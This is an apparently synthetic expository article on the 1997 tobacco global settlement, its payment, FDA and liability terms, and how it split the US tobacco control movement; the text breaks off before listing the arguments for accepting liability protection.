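# Negotiated deals with the tobacco industry and how they divided the tobacco control movement

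## Cigarette makers, health groups and Washington before 1997

The tobacco control movement in the United States is a loose alliance of medical charities, advocacy groups, researchers and public officials who try to reduce smoking through law, taxes and public education. In 1997, and again in the 2000s, its members split over whether to support federal laws that cigarette companies had helped negotiate. Some thought a bargain was the only way to get strong regulation through Congress, while others expected the companies to gain more from any bargain than the public would. Companies that develop artificial intelligence have more recently begun to endorse laws for their own industry, which is another reason to study the tobacco dispute.

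By the mid-1990s five companies made nearly all the cigarettes sold in the United States. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, was the largest, followed by R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, with Liggett a distant fifth. Smoking killed about 400,000 Americans a year, according to an essay by James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, that the Alaska State Legislature (1997) circulated for a hearing on tobacco. Yet Congress had explicitly exempted tobacco from several consumer safety laws, as the U.S. Surgeon General noted in 2000. Cigarette makers' main federal duties concerned warnings and advertising, and came from two laws that critics of the later deals cited repeatedly.

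### The laws of 1965 and 1970

In January 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, published overwhelming evidence that smoking is dangerous. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a rule on cigarette marketing. By June it had announced that it would require warnings both on packs and in advertisements. It then postponed the rule while Congress considered the issue.

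Congress passed a milder measure, the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. *Reducing Tobacco Use*, the Surgeon General's report of 2000, describes the terms. Companies had to print "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" in small type on a side panel of the pack. In return, no federal, state or local authority could require any other health warning on the pack, and for three years the FTC could not require warnings in advertisements.

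Lawyers call this preemption, meaning that a federal law displaces state or local laws on the same matter. Some federal laws set a minimum that states may exceed, but a preemptive law also sets a maximum, so a company that fears strict rules in some states has good reason to want one. Representative John Moss of California objected in 1965 that the bill would stop state and local health authorities from ever imposing anything stronger. Anthony Celebrezze, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, had asked for large type on the front of the pack, with the details left to a regulator, but he got neither. The companies had meanwhile offered a voluntary advertising code with fines of $100,000, but its enforcement provisions lapsed soon after the Act passed.

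The second compromise took cigarette advertising off radio and television. Congress passed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act in its 1969–70 session, and the ban took effect on 2 January 1971. At the time, a federal rule called the Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters who aired one side of a controversial public issue to give some time to the other. Regulators had applied it to cigarette commercials, so stations were running anti-smoking messages free of charge. That obligation ended when the commercials stopped. A group of broadcasters challenged the ban in court, without the cigarette companies, and lost by two votes to one. The dissenting judge, J. Skelly Wright, opposed smoking and dissented because he predicted that the ban would help the industry by silencing its critics. *Reducing Tobacco Use* concludes that he was right.

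Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, became the best-known academic opponent of bargaining with the industry, and he based much of his case on these two laws. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argued that the companies accept short-term setbacks to protect long-term interests. They wrote that the free messages had affected the public more than the commercials had, and that the companies moved their marketing money elsewhere. They also blamed the 1965 law for blocking local control of cigarette advertising. That somewhat overstates the first law's effect, since its text dealt with warning statements; the second law brought the wider bar on state rules about cigarette advertising. Their criticism of the two laws together still has force. It is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a law or an agency is shaped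 to serve the regulated industry rather than the public.

### Why smokers lost in court

Warning labels also helped cigarette makers defend themselves in court, which few health advocates had foreseen. Smokers had been suing the companies since about 1954, according to *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, an appendix to a later Surgeon General's report from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The early suits alleged deceit, negligence or broken warranties, but the medical evidence was weak. By the 1980s the evidence was strong, and plaintiffs turned to strict liability, which holds a maker responsible for a defective product even without proof of carelessness. The companies replied that smokers had freely chosen to smoke and so had assumed the risk. Juries accepted this argument even though the companies denied there was a risk, and the label on every pack made it easier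 to accept. Defence lawyers answered claims of addiction by citing the millions who had quit. They also used pretrial inquiries to look for anything in a plaintiff's life that might seem reckless or immoral.

The cost of suing also protected the companies, which refused to settle any case and contested every step. Plaintiffs' lawyers worked for a share of the winnings, so they would not be paid until they had won at trial and on every appeal. Rose Cipollone, a dying smoker in New Jersey, sued in 1983. Four years after her death, a jury awarded $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. The case went to the Supreme Court, and her estate's lawyer withdrew in 1992. *Reducing Tobacco Use* puts the plaintiff's side at about $650,000 in expenses and some $2.9 million in unpaid legal time, against an estimated $75 million or more for the industry. One tobacco control advocate estimated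 that the companies were spending $600 million a year to fight about 50 cases.

In the Cipollone case, the Supreme Court held that the second labelling law blocked any claim that a company had failed to warn smokers in its advertising after 1969, so preemption now applied to private suits as well as state rules. The justices left claims of fraud and conspiracy open, but plaintiffs lacked proof of what the companies had known.

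### The documents and the FDA's rule

On 25 February 1994 David Kessler, the commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote to an anti-smoking coalition that evidence was mounting that nicotine is powerfully addictive and that cigarette makers control its level. He relied chiefly on a document from the Cipollone case. That spring someone leaked internal Brown & Williamson papers to the press. They showed that the company had studied nicotine for years, withheld findings on addiction and disease, and let its lawyers help manage the research. On 14 April the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath, with a large television audience watching, that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

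Kessler's FDA used the same evidence to argue that it had jurisdiction over cigarettes. The agency regulates drugs and medical devices, and no law explicitly gave it authority over cigarettes. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Feder, 2004), an analysis for Congress, explains the FDA's reasoning. The governing statute defines a drug as an article "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body." Nicotine plainly has such effects, since it stimulates, sedates and satisfies addiction. Intent was harder to show, because no cigarette company advertised its product as a drug. The FDA argued that any reasonable manufacturer would foresee people smoking to satisfy addiction, that people do smoke for that reason, and that thousands of pages of company documents showed the makers had designed cigarettes for that purpose.

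If nicotine was a drug, the cigarette was a device for delivering it, and the two together made a "combination product". The statute let the FDA regulate such a product under either the drug rules or the device rules, and the agency chose the device rules because they were more flexible. One of them allows it to restrict the sale of a device if the device's potential for harm means there is no other way to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

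The final rule of 28 August 1996 aimed at minors. It covered the following:

- **Sales.** No sales to anyone under 18, with photo identification for buyers under 27. Vending machines and self-service displays could remain only in adult-only premises, and free samples had to stop.
- **Advertising.** No outdoor advertisements within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. Magazines with many young readers could carry only black text on white.
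- **Promotion.** No caps or T-shirts with cigarette brands, and no brand sponsorship of sporting or cultural events.
- **Labelling.** Packs and advertisements had to carry the words "Nicotine-Delivery Device for Persons 18 and Older."

The rule did not limit what a cigarette could contain, though device law gave the agency room to try that later. It was legally vulnerable because drugs and devices must be safe and effective to stay on the market. Cigarettes are neither, so critics said the FDA's own reasoning obliged it to ban them. The agency conceded that cigarettes are unsafe but replied that a ban would leave more than 40 million addicted people in withdrawal, overwhelm the health system and create a huge black market. Those were sensible policy reasons, but they were hard to reconcile with the statute, and in 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's theory by five votes to four. In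 early 1997 that decision was still years away. The companies and the advertising industry had challenged the rule before a federal judge in North Carolina, and both sides had something to lose by waiting for his ruling.

### The health groups and their allies

The oldest organisations in the field were the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association, national charities funded mainly by public donations. They had reach and respectability, and something to lose in a fight. The Cancer Society, with an annual income of about $390 million, did not take up the issue of cigarette advertising until 1983. The three lobbied in Washington through a joint coalition. Its lawyer, Matthew Myers, had been lead author of a 1981 FTC staff report on how little smokers knew about the dangers of smoking.

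Myers then moved to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group that opened in 1996. Its main funder was the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health philanthropy, with support from the Cancer Society and others. William Novelli, a former marketing executive, was its president, and Myers was its senior lawyer and strategist. The Campaign sought to influence Congress, the White House and the national press, and its main goal was FDA authority over tobacco.

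Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, in Berkeley, California, began as the Group to Alleviate Smoking Pollution and became a national organisation in 1986, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's chronology. Julia Carol was its co-director, and Glantz had been among its early leaders. The group depended on its members and worked by persuading one city council at a time to ban smoking in restaurants and workplaces. Preemption is close to the worst thing a legislature can do to such a group, because a single weak state or federal law can undo years of local victories. Tobacco companies tried to do this in California in 1994, when they spent $18.9 million on Proposition 188, a ballot measure to replace the state's local smoking laws with a weaker statewide standard. Fewer than 30 per cent of voters supported it.

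Glantz concluded from such contests that health groups do best when they stay united and refuse to make deals. His preferred example was the ban on smoking aboard airliners, which Congress enacted in stages from 1988 over the industry's fierce opposition. In 1997 a group with tobacco-industry ties sued his university over his study of smoke-free restaurants, but a judge dismissed the case.

Two former officials had more standing than any organisation. C. Everett Koop, Surgeon General for most of the 1980s, had called for a smoke-free society by 2000 and issued the 1986 report that identified secondhand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. Kessler, a paediatrician and lawyer, left the FDA early in 1997. Neither answered to donors or members on tobacco, and both cared a good deal about whether the FDA would keep its new powers.

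### The state suits and Liggett's separate peace

On 23 May 1994, while the FDA worked on its rule, Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, sued the tobacco industry for the money his state had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for the poor. His counterpart in Minnesota, Hubert Humphrey III, followed in August, together with the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield. The companies had beaten smokers in court by arguing that they had chosen the risk, but they could not argue this about a state. They also could not easily wear the states down through long litigation, because the attorneys general had hired private trial lawyers who had money of their own.

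The suits were far from certain to succeed. Tierney pointed out in early 1997 that the states' legal theories had yet to work against tobacco. The governors of Mississippi and Arizona tried to stop their own attorneys general. The industry could also argue that smokers who die early save the public money on pensions and nursing homes. Even so, in February 1997 Indiana became the 22nd state to sue. Private suits multiplied too, although in May 1996 a federal appeals court broke up the Castano case, which lawyers from more than 50 firms had brought for all addicted smokers in the country. By the end of 1997 each of the five companies faced between 364 and 547 suits, according to *Lawsuits Facing the Cigarette Industry* (1998), a count by GAO, Congress's audit office. A strategy of spending without limit on every case was harder to sustain with that many suits.

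Liggett, the smallest company, was the first to settle. It had 2.2 per cent of the market (Los Angeles Times, 1996). Frontline's *1996*, a public-television account of the deals, reports that Liggett was running out of money and that Bennett LeBow, who controlled its parent Brooke Group, believed a single victory by any state would bankrupt it. In March 1996 he settled with the Castano lawyers for 5 per cent of pretax profit over 25 years. Two days later he settled with five states for $5 million over ten years and up to 7.5 per cent of pretax profit. No tobacco company had ever agreed to pay anything over a claim that cigarettes harm health. Liggett also promised to follow the advertising rules that the FDA had proposed. *Landmark Settlement Boosts Foes of the Tobacco Industry*, in The Christian Science Monitor, observed that this in effect conceded the agency's jurisdiction.

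Liggett reached a second settlement, with 22 states, on 20 March 1997. This time it admitted that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema, that nicotine is addictive, and that the industry markets to teenagers. It agreed to print an addiction warning on its packs, to let its employees testify, and to hand over documents, including notes of meetings with the other companies. Those companies went to court in North Carolina the same day to keep the papers sealed.

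The money mattered little in the Liggett deal. Liggett promised the states a quarter of its pretax income for 25 years, which press reports valued at $750 million, but Frontline noted that the company would have paid nothing for 1996 because it lost money that year. In *Precedent Setting Tobacco Settlement Announced*, a release from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, Attorney General Christine Gregoire said she expected little cash but a great deal of help against the bigger companies. In *Statement*, Novelli (1997) applauded the attorneys general on behalf of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and said the deal showed the need for FDA action. The Cancer Society also welcomed the deal.

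The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group in New York, dissented. In an article the following month, it asked what Liggett had received in return. On the day of the settlement, a judge in Mobile, Alabama, had approved a class action that smokers could not leave to sue on their own, which appeared to shield Liggett from private suits nationwide. Richard Daynard, a law professor who had long promoted tobacco litigation, called the ruling "shaky."

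Liability protection means any legal limit on suits against the companies, from a ban on class actions to a yearly cap on damages. Opponents would call all such limits immunity. The risk of private suits affected share prices. When a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to a lung cancer patient in August 1996, shares in Philip Morris fell 14 per cent, although the company was not a defendant. ACSH concluded that the other cigarette makers would be eager for a deal like Liggett's, with modest tax-deductible payments in exchange for protection from lawsuits, and it urged health groups to block one.

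## What the June 1997 settlement offered each side

The larger cigarette makers were already looking for a deal when Liggett signed its second one. Two days earlier, on 18 March 1997, their lawyers had met Joe Rice, a plaintiffs' lawyer, in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to a PBS timeline, no major tobacco company had ever met with an opposing lawyer outside a lawsuit before. Three months later the talks produced the global settlement, an agreement between cigarette companies, state attorneys general and private lawyers that would take effect only if Congress made it law.

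### How the talks began

The companies negotiated mainly because of the state suits. In *Response to Supplementary Questions on the Global Tobacco Settlement*, written for a Senate committee on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute, Levy (1997) argued that the states had changed the rules to make sure they won. In 1994 Florida had abolished the assumption-of-risk defence in suits to recover Medicaid costs, and most other states that sued were asking judges to disregard it. The states also proposed to prove harm with statistics about smokers in general, whereas an individual smoker had to prove what caused his own illness. Levy went too far in concluding that the companies could not overcome these disadvantages, since no state had yet won at trial. But about 40 states had sued by June, and Wall Street analysts thought the companies wanted to talk because there were so many cases.

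Matthew Myers, the lawyer for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, joined the talks at the White House's insistence. In the Frontline interview *Matthew Myers*, he recalled that Phil Carlton, an emissary for the companies, had approached Mike Moore of Mississippi, who was inclined to refuse. The attorney general of North Carolina and Bruce Lindsey, an aide to President Clinton, then asked Moore to attend at least one meeting. The White House wanted someone there to speak for public health, and Myers had known Vice President Al Gore since working on warning labels at the FTC. Moore, his outside lawyer Dick Scruggs, Myers and John Coale, one of the Castano lawyers, met Carlton in Myers's office on 31 March.

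The chief executives of Philip Morris and RJR Nabisco, Geoffrey Bible and Steven Goldstone, came to the next meeting, on 3 April in Crystal City, Virginia. Myers found them persuasive but vague. Their lawyers then went through the attorneys general's agenda item by item, and were specific enough that he thought the offer deserved a reply. In return the companies wanted an end to all lawsuits and no criminal prosecution, which Myers considered outrageous. He had expected the talks to collapse that afternoon, but he stayed after a conference call with the heads of several large health organisations. His right to negotiate at all soon became a separate dispute. Lonnie Bristow, a past president of the American Medical Association, joined the talks later.

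In *Tobacco Negotiations*, a memo to the president, Lindsey (1997) reported substantial progress by 9 June. The last five days of talks took place in two Washington hotels, as Time's *Sorry Pardner* recounts. Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco talks continue on small details* reported that the two sticking points were whether sick smokers could still win punitive damages and how much control the FDA would have over nicotine. On 20 June Moore announced "the most historic public-health achievement in history." Steven Parrish of Philip Morris called the proposal "a bitter pill" in remarks that Frontline later broadcast.

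### Payments and marketing limits

Unless another source is named, the terms below come from the full agreement as published by the National Center for Public Policy Research, a think tank (*Text*, 1997). Five companies had negotiated it: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and UST, a maker of smokeless tobacco. They would pay $10 billion when the law was signed, then $8.5 billion in the first year, $9.5 billion in the second, $11.5 billion in the third, $14 billion in the fourth and $15 billion a year from the fifth. The payments would total $368.5 billion over 25 years and continue after that.

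In *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement*, a Congressional Budget Office analysis, Antos, Rarick and colleagues (1998) broke down where the money would go. The states would get about $193 billion. Another $77 billion would cover judgments and settlements in private suits, $73 billion would go to public health work such as anti-smoking campaigns and help for people trying to quit, and $25 billion would fund medical research.

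The companies would have paid much less than the headline figure. The annual payments would rise with inflation but shrink in proportion if adults bought fewer cigarettes. With that adjustment, Antos and colleagues expected the companies to pay $288 billion to $298 billion if prices rose only enough to cover the payments. The companies could also deduct every payment from taxable income. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its statement *Taxpayers Burned in Deal with Devil* (1997), put the lost tax revenue at more than $120 billion.

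In exchange for liability protection, the companies accepted every marketing limit in the FDA's 1996 rule and several more:

- **Advertising.** No outdoor or internet advertisements, no human figures or cartoons (which would retire the Marlboro Man and Joe Camel), and no payments to place cigarettes in films or on television.
- **Sales.** No vending machines at all, and a licence for every retailer.
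- **Warnings.** Blunt messages such as "Smoking can kill you" across the top quarter of the front of the pack.
- **Smoking in public.** Separately ventilated smoking areas in most public buildings, with exemptions for bars, casinos and most restaurants. States and cities could set stricter rules.
- **Industry bodies and documents.** The companies would close their lobbying arm, the Tobacco Institute, and their joint research council. They would open an archive of internal papers but could withhold those they claimed as legally privileged, subject to challenge before three federal judges.

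These limits went well beyond anything Congress had enacted, but they did not affect most marketing spending. Antos and colleagues calculated that 20 per cent of the industry's $5.1 billion marketing budget in 1996 went to forms of promotion the deal would ban, and another 12 per cent to forms it would restrict. The remaining 68 per cent went to promotion the companies could continue, such as coupons and payments to retailers.

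Preemption played a smaller part in the settlement than it had in 1965. States would keep their power to tax cigarettes and to restrict sales and smoking. But the existing federal bar on state rules about warnings and advertising would stay, and states would have little room to regulate how cigarettes were made.

### The FDA's authority and its conditions

While the talks were under way, a federal judge in North Carolina ruled that the FDA could regulate cigarettes under its 1996 rule but could not restrict their advertising. Both sides appealed. In the global settlement, the companies accepted the advertising limits the judge had struck down, and the attorneys general agreed to new conditions on the FDA's authority to regulate cigarettes.

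The agreement confirmed that the FDA could set product standards, meaning rules on what a cigarette may contain. For at least 12 years, however, the agency could only reduce nicotine gradually and could not eliminate it. Before it required any change to the product, it would have to show three things:

1. The change would significantly reduce the health risks to smokers.
2. The change was technologically feasible.
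3. The change would not create significant demand for contraband, or for other tobacco products that did not meet the standard.

The FDA would also have to use formal rulemaking, a slow procedure that resembles a trial. Courts normally uphold an agency's rule unless it is arbitrary, but here the FDA would need "substantial evidence" for its findings. After 12 years it could eliminate nicotine, but only if it met a still stricter standard of proof and waited at least two years before starting, to give Congress time to intervene.

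The contraband condition addressed a real problem. Levy noted that after Canada raised its cigarette tax, smuggled cigarettes made up an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of consumption, and the government had to lower the tax. But the clause required the FDA to prove, before acting, that a black market would not develop. Judges would defer to the agency only within its field of expertise, which does not include black markets, as Weissman pointed out in *The Great Tobacco Bailout*, an article hostile to the deal. Even if the FDA won in court, a company could later petition for a review on the ground that contraband had appeared. With all these conditions, it is hard to see how the agency could have made a major change to cigarettes quickly.

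### Look-back penalties

The companies would owe look-back penalties if youth smoking failed to fall by set amounts. By the fifth year, the share of teenagers who smoked every day had to be 30 per cent below its average for roughly the previous decade. The required drop rose to 50 per cent by the seventh year and 60 per cent by the tenth. Because teenage smoking had been rising since 1992, the cuts from its level at the time would have been even larger.

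The industry would owe $80 million for each percentage point by which it missed a target for reducing youth smoking. The negotiators chose that figure to approximate the lifetime profit from the extra young smokers. At that rate, if youth smoking had not fallen by the tenth year, the industry would have owed $4.8 billion for a shortfall of 60 points. But a cap limited the penalty to $2 billion a year, so any shortfall beyond 25 points added nothing to it. A company could also recover up to three-quarters of its share by proving that it had obeyed the law and taken all reasonable steps.

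Gravelle (1998) calculated in *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement*, a study for Congress, that the maximum penalty came to about 8 cents a pack, or about 2 cents with the full rebate. The incentive for any one company was even weaker, because the companies would divide the bill by market share, regardless of what each had done about its own teenage customers. Most of the benefit of one company's restraint would go to its competitors. Antos and colleagues doubted that the industry would meet the targets, because even the first was within reach only under the most optimistic assumptions about how teenagers respond to price.

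### Liability protection

The companies did not get the complete immunity they had asked for in April. The final terms covered civil suits only, and individual smokers could still sue for their medical costs, lost wages and other losses. The main limits were these:

- **Government suits and class actions.** The law would end the existing ones and forbid new ones. It would also extinguish all claims based on addiction alone.
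- **Combined trials.** Courts would have to try smokers' cases one at a time unless the company agreed otherwise. This applied to future misconduct as well as past.
- **Punitive damages.** Nobody could win these for anything the companies had done before the law took effect. They would remain available for later conduct.
- **Yearly cap.** Judgments and settlements in any year could not cost the industry more than a third of a base payment set out in the agreement. David Ogden of the Justice Department, testifying at the hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Civil Liability Portions of the Proposed Tobacco Settlement* (1998), put the cap at $2 billion in the first year, rising to $5 billion by the ninth. Successful plaintiffs would wait for any excess.

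Another clause would have let the companies subtract 80 cents from their annual payment for every dollar they paid to plaintiffs. A $1 million award to a smoker would have cost the industry only $200,000 more than it already owed.

On paper, the deal preserved every injured smoker's right to full compensation, as its supporters said. But the Cipollone case, in which the plaintiff's side spent far more than the jury awarded, suggests how little that right might be worth. Lawyers could justify such costs if they could spread them over thousands of clients or hope for punitive damages. The deal prevented them from spreading costs this way and ruled out punitive damages for past conduct. In *Tobacco Settlement*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported that one trial lawyer told him he could not afford to take a single smoker's case even if the client gave him $1 million for expenses.

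How much smokers would have given up depends on what they could have won without a deal. Ogden told the House committee that victims had so far received virtually nothing through the courts, and that many judges had refused to allow class actions over tobacco. Newly released documents had, however, improved smokers' chances of compensation.

### Who would have paid

A typical annual payment was $15 billion, or about 63 cents for each of the roughly 24 billion packs Americans smoked in 1997. In their economic analysis *The Tobacco Deal*, Bulow and Klemperer (1998) estimated that manufacturers earned an operating profit of 33 cents on a pack that sold for about $1.90. The companies could not have absorbed a charge nearly twice their profit, so they would have had to raise prices. The agreement called for them to do so, since higher prices discourage smoking.

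Smokers do not cut back much when prices rise. Antos and colleagues assumed a starting average price of $2.01 and a 4 per cent drop in sales for every 10 per cent price increase. On those assumptions, a 63-cent rise would cut sales by about 13 per cent, which would also reduce the yearly payment. The table also includes Bulow and Klemperer's profit figure, on the assumption that the companies keep earning 33 cents a pack.

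| | Before the deal | After a 63-cent rise |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of a pack | $2.01 | $2.64 |
| Packs sold in a year | 24 billion | 21 billion |
| Settlement payment | none | $13 billion |
| Manufacturers' operating profit | $7.9 billion | $6.9 billion |

Smokers would have paid about $13 billion more a year, and the companies would have lost about $1 billion in profit. Bulow and Klemperer reached the same totals and called the payments a tax increase under another name. A person who smoked a pack a day would have paid about $230 more a year. The burden would have fallen most heavily on the poor, who smoke more than the rich. Gravelle found that existing cigarette taxes of about 50 cents a pack already took more than 5 per cent of income from the poorest families that smoked, and the settlement would have more than doubled that charge.

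A 13 per cent fall in cigarette sales from the price rise would still be a large gain for health, and it would happen because smokers, rather than shareholders, faced the cost. But for the same reason, the $368.5 billion was a poor measure of how severely the deal punished the companies. The exception was the initial $10 billion, which did not depend on future sales and so, Gravelle argued, should in theory have fallen on shareholders.

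The companies might even have profited from the settlement. One clause allowed them to "jointly confer, coordinate or act in concert" to reduce youth smoking, despite the antitrust laws that forbid competitors to fix prices. Because raising prices is one way to reduce youth smoking, the companies might have been able to coordinate price increases, though the Justice Department would have had to approve their plans. In *Competition and the Financial Impact of the Proposed Tobacco Settlement* (1997), the Federal Trade Commission's staff warned that such coordination could push prices well above what the payments required. If prices rose by twice the amount of the payments, the companies would make $123 billion more after tax over 25 years than if they only passed the payments on. The staff called that outcome possible but uncertain, and the industry disputed much of their analysis.

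### What the companies and their investors valued

The FTC staff calculated that, without any extra coordination, the companies could obtain the limits on lawsuits for as little as $15 billion in lost after-tax profit over 25 years. Wall Street analysts agreed that the companies wanted those limits more than anything else in the deal. An Oppenheimer analyst described the result as "virtual immunity", and one at Goldman Sachs stressed that the companies could at last plan ahead. A known annual charge that customers will mostly pay is much easier to plan for than the risk of an enormous verdict in any given year, which makes even a profitable company hard to value.

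Weissman reported that investors bid tobacco stocks up by 15 per cent as word of the talks leaked out. Gary Black, an analyst at Sanford Bernstein, forecast that shares in Philip Morris, RJR Nabisco and UST would rise by more than a further 45 per cent if the deal became law. Bible's stock options stood to gain about $73 million.

The rise in tobacco share prices is good evidence that investors preferred the deal to continued litigation, though critics took it as proof that the attorneys general had been outmanoeuvred. It is weaker evidence about public health, because shareholders could gain without health advocates losing. Smokers would supply most of the money, and investors would benefit from the removal of risk even if fewer people smoked. Gravelle added that the size of any rise depends on how far share prices already reflected the lawsuits, which nobody could measure. The rise does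 suggest that the companies could have conceded more and still found a deal worthwhile.

### Why the deal needed Congress

The attorneys general could drop their own suits by signing a contract, but they could not sign away the rights of people who had taken no part in the talks, such as a smoker in Ohio, a health insurer or someone who would fall ill in 2010. Only a federal law could stop such people from bringing a class action or seeking punitive damages in state court. At the 1998 hearing Henry Hyde, the committee's chairman, noted that the limits would also affect asbestos companies, which wanted cigarette makers to share the cost of injuries to smokers who had worked with asbestos.

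Other terms needed a federal law too. The negotiators could not define the FDA's authority, suspend the antitrust laws, or bind cigarette makers that refused to sign. Those companies could have undercut the signatories by selling without the extra 63 cents, so the agreement called for Congress to make them pay a fee for public health programmes and place 150 per cent of their share of the other payments in a reserve fund. They could not reclaim what was left in the fund for 35 years. The FTC staff expected this to burden small firms and discourage new ones.

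Congress also had a reason to want the companies' consent, because a law banning most cigarette advertising might violate the First Amendment, which gives commercial speech some protection. The companies agreed to the limits in binding contracts and court orders and waived any constitutional objection. Congress could raise cigarette taxes or strengthen the FDA without the industry's consent, but it could not be sure of imposing all the advertising limits without it.

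Levy argued that even if Congress enacted the limits on lawsuits, together they could deprive injured people of due process, because the Supreme Court had suggested that a legislature may not abolish long-standing rights to sue without a reasonable substitute. A more immediate problem for the companies was that the agreement did not bind Congress, which could keep the regulation, increase the payments, and leave out the protection from lawsuits that had led the companies to negotiate.

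## How the health groups divided over the settlement

According to Nader, the White House had told the main health and consumer groups that President Clinton would not approve a settlement without their agreement. That gave them influence over the deal if they could agree among themselves. But by the autumn of 1997 they had formed two rival coalitions.

### From the first news to the Koop-Kessler report

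Reports of secret talks between the companies and some attorneys general first became public in the summer of 1996. In their early history of the division, Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) recall that tobacco control advocates all condemned the talks. Elizabeth Whelan, president of the American Council on Science and Health, later warned the attorneys general that people would remember them as "having sold out to the tobacco industry" if they granted immunity.

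The advocates stopped agreeing in April 1997, when news broke of the second round of talks and of Matthew Myers's part in them. On 7 May his employer, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, joined the Cancer Society, the Heart Association, the American Medical Association (AMA) and the American Academy of Family Physicians in publicly defending the talks. In the Campaign's *Statement About Tobacco Settlement Discussions* (1997), the five groups wrote that they shared their critics' concerns but had decided to continue. The Lung Association did not sign, although the Campaign had named it in April as one of the groups it was consulting.

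Representative Henry Waxman of California, a leading critic of the industry, wanted the health groups to work out a common position before any deal reached Congress. On 22 May he and a bipartisan group of colleagues asked C. Everett Koop and David Kessler to chair a committee that would advise them. The Advisory Committee on Tobacco Policy and Public Health met three times in June, always in open session, and reported in July. Its members came from 23 organisations and included most of the people who would lead the coming dispute:

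- Myers and William Novelli of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids
- John Seffrin of the Cancer Society and John Garrison of the Lung Association
- Julia Carol of Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights
- Richard Daynard, the law professor, for his Tobacco Products Liability Project
- Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the FTC, for the Advocacy Institute, which trained campaigners

The committee wanted the FDA to have full authority over nicotine and every other ingredient, including the power to phase nicotine out, with no special conditions or waiting periods. It also called for smoke-free workplaces, insurance cover for people trying to quit, much higher cigarette taxes and help for tobacco farmers. States and cities would stay free to pass stricter laws. Its targets for cutting youth smoking were close to the settlement's, at 65 per cent rather than 60 by the tenth year. The main difference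 was in enforcement, where the committee wanted uncapped penalties, charged as far as possible to each company for its own failures.

The committee was less clear about lawsuits. Koop and Kessler wrote in their introduction that this was "not a report on liability for the past." But the task force that the Advocacy Institute chaired recommended that "all currently available avenues of litigation, both civil and criminal, must be fully preserved." Supporters of a deal could cite the introduction, and opponents could cite the recommendation. Both coalitions later endorsed the report.

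"Let's Make a Deal," an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called the committee's plan "a wish list rather than a serious proposal." The co-chairs thought it was "neither incremental nor utopian." But the criticism had some merit, because the committee did not explain how Congress would pass such a law over the industry's opposition, which was the question that divided the health groups.

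### ENACT and Save Lives, Not Tobacco

By the end of July the largest organisations had published their own positions on the settlement. Myers called it "the single most fundamental change in the history of tobacco control." The Heart Association and the Cancer Society saw serious flaws in it but thought Congress could build on it. The AMA offered its support if Congress removed the special conditions on the FDA, except the 12-year wait before the agency could eliminate nicotine, and raised the look-back penalty from $80 million to between $400 million and $450 million for each percentage point. The higher penalty was meant to reflect the social cost of smoking rather than the companies' profit.

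The Lung Association rejected the settlement outright. Its policy brief of 21 July, "Tobacco Industry Bailout", quoted Martin Broughton, the chief executive of British American Tobacco, who thought the FDA was unlikely ever to regulate nicotine under such terms and said "the contraband part gives me the most comfort."

The groups that wanted to improve the deal formed Effective National Action to Control Tobacco, or ENACT, on 1 October. Two weeks earlier, President Clinton had declined to accept the settlement as written and asked Congress for a stronger law. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids organised the coalition. Its other founding members were the Cancer Society, the Heart Association, the AMA, the national academies of family physicians and of pediatrics, the colleges of chest physicians and of preventive medicine, two associations of state and local health officials, and Partnership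 for Prevention, a policy group. Myers, Novelli, Seffrin and Randolph Smoak of the AMA were its most prominent figures. ENACT had 50 members by the time the Senate debated a bill in 1998.

ENACT's founding statement listed ten elements of a good law, from FDA authority to help for farmers, but did not mention lawsuits, and the coalition stayed silent on them for months. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Smoking Groups Appear to Close Ranks* (1998) reported that the coalition had been willing to accept a ban on class actions in return for advertising limits and large payments. ENACT had hoped Koop would be its spokesman, but he declined in October. California Healthline's *Public Health*, a press digest, reports that in a letter to Stanton Glantz explaining his decision, he called the coalition too meek and said it could lose measures that would reduce teenage smoking.

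That same month, opponents of any liability protection began organising as Save Lives, Not Tobacco: The Coalition for Accountability. The coalition launched publicly on 22 January 1998 with more than 200 member groups and later grew to more than 350. The Lung Association was the only large national health charity or medical society to oppose liability protection without qualification. The coalition also included Public Citizen, Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, the American Medical Women's Association, the National Medical Association (which represents Black physicians) and the National Association of Counties. Garrison, William Godshall of Smokefree Pennsylvania and Yvonnecris Smith Veal, a past president of the National Medical Association, spoke for the coalition at the launch. The coalition had little money but could call on hundreds of local groups to lobby.

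Opponents of the settlement wanted different things. A Washington Monthly review of Pertschuk's later book, written by a reporter who had covered the events, distinguishes advocates such as Glantz from Koop and Kessler. Glantz and his allies hoped to bankrupt the industry and expected Washington to spoil any reform. Koop and Kessler believed Congress could pass a good law but kept asking for a stronger one, so they could still work with ENACT, which Glantz regarded as part of the problem.

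### The argument for accepting some liability protection

ENACT's members seldom argued publicly for liability protection. The fullest statement of their reasoning is the AMA task force's study of the settlement, *Analysis, Report, and Recommendations* (1997). Combined with what other supporters were saying, it gives an argument with four premises:

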